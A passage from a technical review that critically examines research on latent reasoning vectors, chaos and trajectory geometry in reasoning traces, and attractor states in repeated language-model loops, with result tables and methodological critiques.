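Aswal and colleagues removed all the latent steps. One control kept COCONUT's training stages but used fixed, learned "pause" tokens in place of vectors fed back from the previous step. Another variant shuffled the order of the stages. The graph task is ProsQA.

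| Model | Graph, with steps | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with steps | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| COCONUT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| COCONUT, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

COCONUT's drop to 7.7% on arithmetic without latent steps may overstate its dependence on them. By the end of its training, COCONUT was no longer trained to answer without latent steps, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. The mixed-stage variant did better without latent steps, perhaps because its training had kept including written reasoning and it reverted to it.

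Aswal and colleagues got firmer evidence from patching, in which they ran the model on one problem while copying in activations from another. On arithmetic, copying activations from all the latent positions together restored more of the other problem's output than copying those from prompt positions, in both COCONUT and CODI. On the graph task, copying the latent activations had no effect. The latent vectors therefore influence answers to arithmetic problems, even though they bring little advantage over answering directly.

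### Reading a solution from the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then asked whether the vectors contain a readable solution. They multiplied each one by the matrix that normally turns a final vector into next-token scores, and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The highest-scoring token was 30 at one latent step and 40 at a later one, before the model answered 70.

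To do this at scale, a program worked backward from the answer through a known correct solution, checking that each number either was given in the question or appeared before the result that needed it. It found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of wrong ones. When the program looked for solutions to other problems instead, it found one in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when a match to any of five counted.

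The search method itself explains part of the gap between right and wrong answers. It first requires the correct result to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position, which is automatically true for every correct answer but for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong ones. At least 43% (24/56) of the wrong answers that pass must therefore have a complete solution. The search also allows numbers from the question, which makes the test easier. Without them, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, because their vectors usually contained intermediate results but not the numbers that produced them.

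A second method, which needs no known solution, is to guess which calculation produced the number at a latent step, change one of the inputs in the question, and check whether the number changes as predicted. For 93% of the correct answers from COCONUT on GPT-2, there was a solution in which every step passed at least one of three such checks. For 67%, there was one in which every step passed all three. This shows that the vectors track the right quantities, but not that the answer depends on them, because the method changes only the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make no causal claim for either method. They suggest that the vectors may be readable because both models learned from written solutions, so models that learn latent reasoning in other ways could be harder to read.

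The controls from Aswal and colleagues give another reason for caution. The pause-token model feeds no vectors back, yet intermediate results were readable from it more often than from CODI. It also showed the pattern that had suggested parallel search in COCONUT. So neither readable intermediate results nor that pattern can be evidence for a mechanism that depends on feeding vectors back.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from models of up to 8 billion parameters. Moving stored latent vectors along directions found with probes improved reasoning without changing the weights. The paper takes this as evidence that the vectors encode meaningful, steerable steps. Steering shows that a direction can affect the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. For example, Aswal and colleagues could change COCONUT's answers on the graph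 task by strongly amplifying selected directions in its latent vectors, although removing those vectors had made almost no difference.

### Recurrent layers in hybrid models

Hybrid language models combine attention with layers that carry a fixed-size state from token to token, such as state-space layers or linear attention. In Mamba, a widely used state-space design, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, give the update for each channel of a layer in a form that simplifies to

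h(t) = α(t)·h(t−1) + β(t)·x(t), with α(t) = exp(−a·Δ(x(t))).

Both a and Δ are positive, so α is always between 0 and 1. If the input stayed constant, the state of a single layer would approach βx/(1 − α) from any starting point, with a time constant of 1/(aΔ) tokens. This is the layer's only fixed point for that input, and no search is needed to find it. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that small disturbances to the state do not grow exponentially from token to token, even when the input changes.

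Nguyen and colleagues instead analyze how token vectors change from layer to layer, treating depth as time. Under simplifying assumptions, including the same parameters in every layer, they prove that the vectors at later positions almost always line up with the first token's vector or point directly away from it. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers, concentration on the first token did increase with depth. These results don't describe what the recurrent state retains over a long text.

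There appears to be no published fixed-point analysis of the recurrent layers in a hybrid model. Any such analysis would have to deal with an incomplete state, because the attention layers can still retrieve earlier tokens from the cache.

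## Applying dynamical analysis to models that reason in sampled tokens

An ordinary reasoning model samples a token between forward passes, which breaks most of the conditions that made it possible to explain recurrent networks. Researchers have still treated the vectors along a reasoning trace as the path of a dynamical system, and have reported chaos, switching regimes and geometric phases that change with model size.

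### Which conditions fail

A recurrent network's state has a fixed size and determines everything that follows. With a language model, one has to choose between those two properties. The text so far determines the distribution of every continuation, but it grows with each token, so the system never returns to an earlier state and has no fixed points in the usual sense. The newest token's vector has a fixed size, but at the last layer it determines only the next token's probabilities and not those of later tokens, because the following pass also reads the cached keys and values of earlier positions. Two traces could have the same last-layer vector and the same next token, then continue with different numbers because calculations a page earlier gave different results.

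The update rule also isn't smooth, because a small change to the final vector either leaves the chosen token unchanged or swaps it for another. This is true even if the program always takes the most probable token (*greedy decoding*), and random sampling adds noise.

Finally, these models have no constant input like the zero that researchers fed to recurrent networks. Each step takes in a new token, and much of the vector at that step depends on that token. The vector would stop changing only if the model kept writing much the same thing.

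### What can still be defined

If the text stays fixed, the whole computation is smooth, so a Jacobian can describe how a small change to an early vector alters later vectors and the next token's probabilities. The Jacobian leaves out any effect that works by changing a token in the text.

To include those effects, one can run the model twice, with and without a small disturbance, and count the tokens until the two texts first differ. Both runs need the same random draws, or no randomness. With independent draws, two undisturbed runs that have a 90% chance of choosing the same token at each step would first differ at the tenth token on average.

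With sampling, unlike greedy decoding, the probability of an answer changes smoothly with the activations, because the next-token probabilities that determine it do. A single run has no such derivatives, so the trajectory of the answer distribution is better suited to dynamical analysis than the path of one trace.

Researchers can also fit a simplified update rule to recorded vectors, or describe the path the vectors trace. Even a sequence of vectors with no dynamics behind it has step lengths, angles and near-repetitions, so descriptions of the path need a baseline for comparison.

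### A disturbance that waits for a token to change

A system is chaotic if it stays within bounds while tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. If δ(t) is the distance between two runs after t steps, then

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) · e^(λt),

where λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*. With λ = 0.05 per token, the distance doubles about every 14 tokens. A negative λ means that the runs converge. Near a fixed point, λ is the logarithm of the size of the largest eigenvalue.

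Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for such growth in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They compared pairs of runs, as the definition requires, whereas Duraipandian and colleagues compared successive steps of one run. They added a random change of size 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the embedded prompt and decoded greedily, so that random sampling could not make the runs diverge. They measured the cosine distance between the last layer's vectors in the two runs, using a sliding window of 16 tokens because a single token's vector was too noisy. Other distance measures and vectors that summarize whole sentences gave broadly similar results.

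In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced the same text. During this stretch, the disturbance was present only in the hidden vectors, and the distance between the two runs' vectors sometimes shrank, giving a negative exponent. Once a token differed, it entered the context of every later step, and the distance jumped and soon leveled off. An exponential curve fits this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues prefer to measure sensitivity by the time to the first different token. They concede that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust estimate of the largest exponent.

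### Chaos or a crossed threshold?

The same pattern would appear without exponential growth if a disturbance shifted the scores of candidate tokens by a small, constant amount. The model would pick the same tokens until it reached a position where the two best candidates were almost tied, and there the disturbance would determine which one it picked.

The threshold and chaos explanations predict different effects of shrinking the disturbance. In an invented example, the disturbance can overturn only near-ties that occur once in 500 tokens. Halving it halves the range of gaps it can overturn, so the average wait rises from about 500 tokens to about 1,000. If the disturbance instead grew exponentially with λ = 0.05, halving it would delay the first difference by only 14 tokens. Measuring the waiting time for many sizes of disturbance would distinguish the two explanations, but Jaca and colleagues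 do not report that curve.

The results they do report fit a threshold at least as well as exponential growth. If the difference between the runs were growing exponentially, we would expect the distance to rise before the first token changed, but it sometimes fell. This is not conclusive, because a difference could grow in cached keys and values that the distance does not include.

The size of the disturbance is another problem. Jaca and colleagues write that it has to exceed the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic, which they put at about 0.0005, but they used smaller values. The comparison is inexact because 16-bit numbers are more finely spaced near zero. Even so, rounding may have influenced which near-ties flipped. If it did, the model would still be sensitive to tiny changes, but the disturbance would no longer be a controlled quantity from which to calculate a growth rate. Repeating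 the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much influence rounding had.

Part of the jump also comes from how distance is measured. Once the texts differ, a position-by-position comparison pairs the vectors of different words. If one run adds a word, every later position is misaligned even if the argument is the same. One of the distance measures corrects for such shifts, but none shows whether the two runs reach different conclusions. The paper's example prompts ask for a review of interstellar propulsion and an essay on childhood and personality, which have no single answer to check. Earlier resampling work found that some single tokens redirect an answer, but many do not.

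### Following the disturbance through the network

To see how a disturbance reaches later tokens, Jaca and colleagues limited attention to the last w tokens. With w = 1, the runs never diverged. With very small windows they diverged almost at once, with intermediate windows they often never diverged, and with large windows they diverged after a delay. Runs can stay identical permanently because, once both have produced the same tokens for long enough, the disturbed prompt can no longer affect them. Stacked layers can carry its influence several windows further, but not indefinitely.

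Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the growth of chaotic disturbances. The experiment confirms that attention carries the disturbance, but it does not show that the disturbance grows. The confirmed result already follows from the architecture, because attention is the only route from the prompt to a later position before any token differs. The test also used an even smaller disturbance, 0.0001, and narrow windows that the model may handle badly.

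They also computed Jacobians for each part of a layer:

- **Feed-forward network.** The largest factor by which it stretches a disturbance was above 1 in every layer. The average over random directions was above 1 in all but the first few layers.
- **Attention.** The largest stretching factor, over all positions together, was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. A disturbance can change both the vectors that attention averages and the weights of that average, and only changes to the weights make the response nonlinear.
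- **Normalization.** This step removes the part of a disturbance that points along the vector and divides the rest by the vector's size.
- **Residual connection.** A disturbance persists in the residual stream even where the other parts suppress it.

The effect of disturbing a single token grew in the early layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Its size was proportional to the initial disturbance, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, as expected for a small enough change to the input of any smooth function. The results were similar in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

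These Jacobians describe layers within a pass, but the exponent describes growth from one token to the next. Even if the same step repeats, a perturbation that it stretches at first may not keep growing. For example, under the rule a(t+1) = 0.5·a(t) + 10·b(t) and b(t+1) = 0.5·b(t), increasing b by 1 raises a by 10 at the next step. But both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the effect on a shrinks to below 0.001 after 20 steps.

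Jaca and colleagues found two further signs of chaos in the shape of a single run. A *recurrence plot* marks every pair of times (i, j) at which the vectors are closer than a threshold. They set the threshold so that 3% or 5% of pairs qualified. Vectors from the first layer gave scattered points, as random noise would. Vectors from the last layer gave many short diagonal lines. Each line marks two stretches of the run that stayed similar for a while and then separated, as happens in chaotic systems such as the Lorenz attractor.

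The other sign was the *correlation dimension*, which measures how fast the share of pairs of vectors closer than ε falls as ε shrinks. If the share is proportional to ε^D, the dimension is D. The last layer's vectors behaved like points on a structure of much lower dimension than the 1,536-dimensional space they occupy, while the first layer's resembled random vectors.

Patterns in the text could explain both more simply. The paper traces stripes and grids in some plots to numbered lists and repeated templates, and finds that blocks often end where the topic changes. With sampling at a temperature of 0.6 instead of greedy decoding, the scaling in the last layer broke down. The paper attributes this to randomness suppressing chaos, but greedy decoding also tends to produce more repetitive text. Feeding human-written text through the same model would show whether the structure depends on the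 model generating the text itself.

### Geometry across scale and subject

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) is a much larger survey, comparing more than 25,000 traces from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on law, science, mathematics and programming. Each trace was greedily decoded and at most 512 tokens long. Anderson concludes that increasing model size reorganizes reasoning differently depending on the subject. Legal reasoning "crystallizes" into fewer dimensions, science and mathematics stay "liquid", and programming forms a "lattice" of separate strategies.

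The main evidence is the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance. For law, it fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. However, Anderson calculated both this number and the clustering measure behind the "lattice" from one vector per trace, taken at the last token of the prompt, so they describe how the model represents the questions before it has written any reasoning.

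The numbers also look like products of a computational limit. The global dimension is exactly 501 for mathematics in both models and for law in the smaller one. Anderson also reports the ratio of the global dimension to a local one, measured within each trace, which implies a local dimension of 51 in four of the eight conditions. A program would return 501 and 51 if it computed only 500 and 50 components and never reached 95% of the variance. If that happened, the unchanged value for mathematics shows only that both models hit the limit.

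Law's drop to 274 could still be real, but the tenfold "untangling" that Anderson reports for law comes mostly from the local dimension rising from 51 to about 280. Programming was also bound to look compact next to law because it had only 164 problems, which cannot vary in more than 163 dimensions, while law had 5,000 cases.

Another measure, *alignment*, does use the traces. It is the cosine similarity between a trace's overall displacement, from the prompt's last token to the trace's last token, and the average displacement for that subject. In law, it rose from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger one. But the traces all start from the same kind of token, and the prompts asked for answers in a fixed format. If the larger model more often finished within 512 tokens, more of its traces would end on the same kind of token, which would raise alignment without any change in the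 reasoning. The two models differ in version as well as size.

Anderson measured the cosine similarity between successive steps, hₜ₊₁ − hₜ and hₜ₊₂ − hₜ₊₁, and found about −0.4 in every subject and both models. Anderson attributes this zigzag to attention and feed-forward layers pulling in opposite directions, but unrelated random points give almost the same value. If the points are independent, with average squared distance σ² from their mean, the expected dot product of successive steps is −σ², because only hₜ₊₁ appears in both, with opposite signs. Each step has an average squared length of 2σ², so the cosine similarity is about −0.5 in high dimensions.

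A value of −0.4 means that vectors one token apart are somewhat more alike than vectors two tokens apart, which is unsurprising in text. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate within a forward pass, which wouldn't by itself make the path zigzag from token to token.

Other work includes a baseline. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same quantity as an angle. On that scale, −0.4 is about 114 degrees, and random points give about 120. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) subtracts each layer's angle from the first layer's to measure how much the network straightens the path. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compares each path with 1,000 random ones, though its paths follow words through the layers instead of along the text.

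Anderson also trained networks to predict a trace's last vector from its first. On legal classification with the 8B model, a decoder trained on the predicted vectors recovered the answer 63.6% of the time, about ten points above the baselines. The first vector therefore contained useful information about the answer, but the network could have recognized the type of case from the prompt rather than learned to skip the reasoning. Anderson acknowledges that the study shows only correlations and that differences between the datasets may explain some of the results.

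### Maps of change across tokens and layers

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, kept every layer. For token t and layer l, they measured two distances:

time change(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖,
layer change(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖.

Together these form a map of where and when the vectors move most. In Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model, correct traces showed larger changes than incorrect ones, mainly in the higher layers near the end of the trace. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, the difference was small. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models also differ in size, family and training data. The map also doesn't control for wording. Correct traces may end with more formulas and formatted answers, and those tokens could cause larger changes.

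Furuya and Tanimura compute one score per trace, called StALT, by averaging the time change over tokens and layers, with more weight on layers where the layer change is large. The weights come from a softmax, so a layer whose change is 5 larger than another's gets about 148 times the weight. If such gaps are common, the score at each token depends almost entirely on one layer.

StALT predicts correctness fairly well, but so does the length of the trace, since models usually write less on problems they get right. The table gives the AUROC for StALT, then for length alone.

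| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.77 |

StALT does better in five of these 15 comparisons, ties in two and does worse in eight. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, it still predicted correctness among traces of similar length, so it is not just a substitute for length. That check covers one model and one dataset, with fairly broad length groups.

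Furuya and Tanimura also tested how StALT changed when they varied the model's training, its thinking mode and the prompt. StALT was higher in the reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-4B than in the base version, and higher still with thinking mode on. It fell steadily when they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the test problems, even as accuracy improved slightly. Average StALT also fell when they put part of a solution in the prompt, but it recovered with the full solution because more answers were correct, and correct answers have higher StALT. Within both the correct and incorrect groups, StALT declined as they supplied more of the solution.

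These results are consistent with StALT tracking how much reasoning a model does for itself. But every intervention also changed what the model wrote, and the score depends on the words. The paper acknowledges that it does not isolate a single causal mechanism. Running the base and reasoning-trained models over the same text would show how much of the difference in their scores remains.

### Drift, noise and switching regimes

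Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted an update rule instead of computing summary statistics. They recorded the last layer's vector at the end of each sentence and modeled its movement as a predictable drift plus random noise. Both depend on a hidden regime z, which can switch between sentences:

h(t+1) = h(t) + V·[M_z·Vᵀh(t) + b_z] + noise_z.

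V holds 40 directions, and M_z and b_z are the matrix and offset for regime z. The form resembles the switching linear models of recurrent networks, but those used Jacobians from the network itself, whereas these matrices are fitted to recorded vectors. A good fit therefore shows that the rule describes the data, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

The data came from eight models without special reasoning training and included about 9,800 traces and 40,000 transitions between sentences. The 40 directions captured about half the variance. A single linear rule predicted the next vector with an R² of 0.51, where 1 is perfect, and the rule with four regimes reached 0.68. Another table in the paper gives 0.74 for the full model.

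A high R² doesn't by itself show that reasoning has dynamics. Sentences in one trace share a topic, so one vector helps predict the next even if the order of sentences is irrelevant. Shuffling the sentence vectors within each trace would provide a baseline. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded small transitions to reduce noise, which could make the remaining movement look more like jumps between distinct regimes. They inferred the regimes with the forward-backward algorithm, which normally uses later observations as well as earlier ones. The formula in the paper uses only earlier observations, but if the algorithm also used later ones, the choice of regime already reflected the vector the model was supposed to predict.

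The rule transferred better between tasks than between models. Fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, it had an R² of 0.73 on that task and 0.65 on StrategyQA with the same model. The corresponding values for Mistral-7B were 0.48 and 0.37. The paper suggests that the four regimes may correspond to phases such as breaking down a problem, forming an answer or getting stuck in a loop, but it does not test these interpretations by moving a model from one regime to another.

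A further experiment inserted misinformation into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B and tracked the probability the models gave the false claim. In most of about 3,000 traces, the model either kept rejecting the claim or moved sharply toward accepting it. A version of the dynamical model with three regimes predicted the final outcome with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma.

For comparison, the paper's table gives 68% and 65% for a small recurrent network. However, the network's R² is 0.57 to 0.58 in the text but 0.46 to 0.48 in the table. A more informative baseline would use only whether and when the misinformation appeared, since that may predict much of the outcome without any model of hidden vectors.

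### Recurrence in reasoning traces

Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026), in *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, quantified recurrence plots. *Determinism* is the share of marked points that lie on diagonal lines at least three points long, which they treat as a sign of repeated patterns of thought. *Laminarity* is the share that lie on vertical or horizontal lines at least that long, which they interpret as stalling.

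They generated 3,600 traces with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on logic-grid puzzles of nine sizes, with 40 puzzles per size and ten traces per puzzle. In each trace, they marked the 10% of last-layer vector pairs that were closest together. They then calculated determinism, laminarity and a related entropy in sliding windows of 150 tokens, and described how each changed along the trace. A classifier used these descriptions to predict the puzzle's size and whether the answer was correct, for puzzles it had not trained on.

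| Information given to the classifier | Puzzle size | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| Recurrence, averaged over the trace | 16.8% | 55.0% |
| Recurrence, changes along the trace | 36.9% | 85.0% |

Guessing the size at random would succeed 11% of the time, so changes in recurrence carry information about size. Their eight-point gain over length was statistically significant in seven of eight test splits. But the comparison used a dozen numbers for recurrence and only one for length, and a simpler linear classifier given the same dozen scored only 29.5%. Recurrence added nothing to length in predicting correctness, and much of the success of both measures comes from differences in puzzle difficulty. The model solved 94% of the easiest size and 2% of the hardest. Based on the published counts, a predictor that always guessed the more common outcome for each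 size would be right 78% of the time.

Repeated wording is a strong alternative explanation. If a text reads A B C D A B C and every copy of a word has the same vector, the repeated phrase produces a diagonal of length three and determinism is 100%. *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2018) shows that such measures, applied to words, correspond to familiar counts of repeated phrases. Hidden vectors also reflect context, so measures computed from them won't match those counts exactly, but Pham and colleagues did not compare their features with word repetition.

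Other studies find related patterns in the text alone. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), exact repetition of five-word phrases rose with problem difficulty. *TRACES* (2026) labeled each reasoning step by type and found more loops and longer runs of one type in incorrect traces. A larger puzzle also gives the model more houses and attributes to list, which could change the pattern of repetition even if the model reasons the same way.

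### From prediction to cause

For a given model, any statistic of a trace's vectors is also a function of its text. The natural control is to run the same text through a different model, as Nikankin and colleagues did for their probes. If the other model's vectors predict correctness just as well, the signal reflects the text rather than the process that produced it.

Continuity between nearby vectors can also come from language. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) attributes it to people planning a few words ahead as they write, a regularity that models learn from human text. Particular words can cause sudden changes. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* reports that information about the correct answer peaks at certain "thinking tokens". A trajectory measure that still predicted correctness after controlling for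 length, topic and the words themselves would be more convincing than any result so far.

Even then, it would not have identified a cause. For recurrent networks, researchers identified one by removing the modifier directions. An equivalent test here would alter the vectors while keeping the text up to that point unchanged, then check whether later text changes as the theory predicts. Carson and Reisizadeh's model is specific enough for such a test. One could move a vector from the regime that rejects misinformation to the one that accepts it and see whether the language model then accepts the false claim. Because the continuation is random, the test would need many rollouts from both the altered and unaltered states, along with a control that moves the vector equally far in a random direction.

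## Repeated loops of text: settling, cycling and recovery from disturbance

One can also study a loop from the outside, treating its text as the state and leaving the hidden vectors aside. If cₜ is the context at turn t and yₜ is what the model writes, then

yₜ ~ P(· | cₜ),  cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, yₜ),

where P is the model's distribution over outputs and U is the context-update rule. The simplest loops have no tools, so nothing enters from outside. If U appends every output, the context only grows, as it does within a single trace. If U keeps only the latest output, or the last few thousand characters, the state stays bounded and the loop can settle on one text or cycle among several.

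When a loop samples its text and every token has some probability, it can eventually leave any text, so it can't settle at a strict fixed point as a recurrent network can. At most, it can settle into regions of text that it enters often and leaves rarely. To find these regions, researchers usually turn each output into a vector with an embedding model, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They then group the vectors into clusters and check whether runs converge on one cluster, cycle among several or keep wandering.

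### One sentence and two prompts

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two such loops for 50 steps each on deepseek-r1:8b, a small reasoning model. Both started from the same sentence about music connecting people across cultures, and each output replaced the one before. In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning, and in the other, to summarize the text and then negate its main idea.

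In the rewriting loop, successive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the starting sentence leveled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, successive outputs mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the start was mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt controls which behavior occurs.

One run per prompt shows that both behaviors are possible, but not how often either prompt produces them or whether another starting sentence would give the same result. The number of clusters in the rewriting run also depended on the permitted spread, falling from five to two to one as Tacheny raised it from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3.

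The definition of a cluster also causes a problem for the negation loop. A cluster must be a stretch of consecutive steps, nearly all with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the step before. A loop that alternated perfectly between two very different sentences would not meet this condition, so the method would find no clusters and could misclassify the cycle as wandering. Comparing each output with the one two steps earlier would reveal the cycle.

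### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, made that comparison. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, using each paraphrase as the next input. Instead of embeddings they used edit distance d, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another and scales the count to between 0 and 1. Their score for a two-step cycle is

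τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the text after round i. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. In one GPT-4o-mini run, the seventh and ninth paraphrases called the filibuster a "safeguard", while the eighth called it a "protection".

Paraphrases resembled the text from two rounds back more than the text from one round back. This is better evidence of a cycle than a high τ alone, because a text that never changed would also score 1. The model probably returns to the earlier text because a paraphrase has to differ from its input, and the earlier text does differ while being fluent and having the right meaning. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous paraphrase, the period rose from two to three, so the length of the cycle depends on what the context-update rule keeps.

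The cycle persisted at higher temperatures, with random changes of prompt and when switching among four models. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, but swapping words lowered it to 0.62. However, the procedure favored repetition, because the researchers generated ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. They also report a two-step cycle when translating text back and forth between languages, but that task returns the text to the same language every second step.

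### Copies of a model in conversation

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between two copies of a model. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the models had specific tasks or roles.

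The theme varies with the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a digest of a later Anthropic system card, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. The lower figure for Opus 4 need not conflict with the earlier one, since a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it. The blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that kept revising a "Growth Contract" whose details neither could supply. A reader of the post doubted that another of its cases was an attractor. In that case, Claude Opus 4.5 had begun its reply with a marker that normally opens the user's turn, so it may only have been confused about the format.

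A recurring theme does not by itself show that conversations have an attractor. Two AI systems with no task may bring up AI consciousness at the start of every conversation, without being drawn to it from other subjects. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) defines an attractor more strictly, as a stable set of behaviors that conversations settle into whatever their topic, so Ko and Geiping started debates between models on 20 controversial topics. A more direct test would be to change the subject partway through a conversation and see whether it returns to the earlier one.

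### Measuring a disturbance against chance

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested recovery by injecting text into running loops. Most of the disturbed loops ran for 30 steps on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, under three context-update rules:

- *Append* adds each output to the context. The model's task was to continue the text.
- *Replace* keeps only the latest output. In one loop the model paraphrased it, and in another it summarized and negated it.
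- *Dialog* adds each output with a speaker's label, as in a chat.

In the standard version, the context kept only its last 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski injected a passage, usually taken from late in another run of the same loop so that it would fit in. Kaplanski located each run by embedding the last 4,000 characters of the context, reducing the vectors to ten dimensions and dividing them into 12 clusters.

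In the append loop, two undisturbed runs from the same start ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time through sampling alone. This is the *stochastic floor*, and a disturbance has to be judged by how far it exceeds it. Kaplanski made 200 runs at each dose:

| Injected tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the control run | Excess over the floor | Changed cluster at injection and ended in that same new cluster |
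|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

A third of the runs would have ended elsewhere even without the disturbance, and the excess over this floor never reached 50 percentage points. Ignoring the floor would make it seem that about 40 tokens are enough to redirect half of all runs. That figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the starting texts came from only five families of prompts.

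Many of the runs that changed cluster did not stay in the new one. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 32 of these were in the new cluster, 13 were back in the original one and 24 were somewhere else.

Dialog loops looked more fragile. After an unrelated passage of 20 tokens, 70% of runs ended in a different cluster from the control, compared with 58% after a passage of 400 tokens. If the passage were causing most of these differences, the longer one should have caused more. Much of the apparent fragility may therefore come from randomness in the dialog loop itself, which would often lead runs to different clusters even without the passage.

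### What the loop remembers

Kaplanski also ran the append loop with its full history. The main measure here was *escape*, meaning that a run changed cluster at the injection and ended outside its original cluster. With a 400-token injection, about 36% of runs escaped under the 12,000-character limit, compared with 53% with full history. With full history, escape reached 75–80% for injections of 1,500 tokens or more.

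Kaplanski's explanation is that the injected passage drops out of the bounded loop's context within 10 to 15 steps, and the model then continues from text that no longer includes it. This is plausible, but the clusters may account for some of the gap between the bounded and full-history loops. At step 15 the context was about 10,000 characters long, and the 400-token passage added about 1,600, so it still fitted within the limit. Both loops therefore held the same kind of text at that step. About the same share of runs should have changed cluster, but 34.5% did so in the bounded loop and 68% in the full-history loop.

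The two experiments may have used separately fitted clusters. The 36% figure also does not match the counts above, where only 56 of 200 runs (28%) changed cluster and ended outside the original one. Assigning all the runs to one fixed set of clusters would show how much of the difference comes from memory.

When the replace loops were first disturbed, the injected passage replaced the model's output and became the entire next context, so nothing of the original run was left to recover. In that test, 94–100% of disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from the control, which made these loops seem the easiest to redirect. Kaplanski therefore showed the model the passage for a single step while keeping the model's own output as the next state. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a different cluster, out of 50 per condition.

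| Loop | 80 tokens, written into the context | 80 tokens, shown once | 200 tokens, written into the context | 200 tokens, shown once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, continue | 54% | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 92% | 32% | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 90% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

The drop of 60 to 80 points in the replace loops is good evidence that most of their apparent fragility comes from the rule. The remaining differences are harder to interpret. Kaplanski suggests that the append rule preserves more of the passage's influence, which would explain its higher rates when the passage appears only once. But 36–40% is close to the append loop's floor of 34.7%, so a passage shown once may have had no effect in the append loop. The replace loops may simply have lower floors.

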